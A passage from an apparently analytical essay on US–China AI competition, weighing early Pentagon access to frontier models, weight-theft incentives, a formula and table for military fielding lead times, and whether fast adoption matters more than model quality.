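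Early access would also make the weights more attractive to steal. If the Pentagon had a model to itself for three months, a thief who copied the weights at the start would have the model three months earlier than one who waited for the release. China could not distil the model during those months, so theft would be the only way to get it. Running the model on the Pentagon's own networks could create more copies of the weights to guard, although networks with no outside connection are harder to steal from than most.

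### The time it takes to field a model

A model gives an army no advantage until soldiers can use it. The lead that counts in war is the time between one side putting a capability into service and the other side doing so:

*lead in the field = lag between models + months of early access + China's fielding time − American fielding time*

Fielding time here means everything between getting the model and relying on it, including testing, connecting it to other systems and training people. With one month of early access, the formula gives these leads, in months:

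| American fielding time | Chinese fielding time | Lead in the field if the lag is 6 | Lead in the field if the lag is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 12 | 3 | −2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

If American and Chinese forces take equally long to field new models, the delay doesn't change the American lead. If American forces take nine months longer, they lose a six-month lead in models and end up three months behind. A month saved in fielding counts as much in this calculation as a month added to the lag, and the Pentagon has more control over its own procedures than over Chinese research.

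Good evidence on fielding times is scarce. Anthropic says a government could field a new ability in autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or finding software flaws in "weeks, not years", but gives no example of an army that has done it. Elbaum's account of the Pentagon suggests that fielding takes much longer. Both could be right, because replacing the model inside a system already in service might take weeks, while building and testing a new weapon around a model could take years.

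A short lead is probably worth most in hacking, because the work needs little beyond the model, some computers and people who know the targets. AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on computer security. A unit that could put a new model to work in one month would then have 3 to 6 months before anyone could download its equal. Defenders can be just as quick. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

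If a weapon takes a year to test, then on the same lags an open model as good as the one inside it would have been available for five to eight months by the time the weapon entered service. The forward-looking lag may be longer, but even GPT-5's 8.4 months is shorter than the year of testing. An enemy would still have to build the open model into its own weapon, so the advantage would come more from engineering and testing than from the secrecy of the weights.

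Some of this testing time is worth keeping. Elbaum warns that frequent updates can change how a model behaves and break abilities it had before. He wants every update to pass automatic checks so that the Pentagon can deploy updates faster without fielding something unreliable. He also wants the armed forces to refine commercial models with recent data from the places where they expect to fight, which China could still lack even if it copied the commercial model.

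### Whether adoption matters more than quality

Anthropic accepts that China could make up for worse models by adopting AI faster. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but China uses them more effectively in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic still ranks model quality as the most important part of the competition, partly because better models win more users.

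Qian is sceptical of many claims that China is ahead in adoption, because people who make them often mistake a government's plans for its achievements. The same caution applies to the military case. A purchase of DeepSeek models is evidence that the Chinese army wants to use AI, but not that its swarms work in combat or that it fields new models faster than the Pentagon does.

Whether fast adoption or having the newest model matters more depends on the task. If last year's models are good enough for sorting reports or planning supplies, the side that adopts them first gains most, and stealing this year's weights would add little. If only the newest model can break into a well-defended network, adopting an older one quickly doesn't help, and the weights are worth the full number of months until the rival has an equal model.
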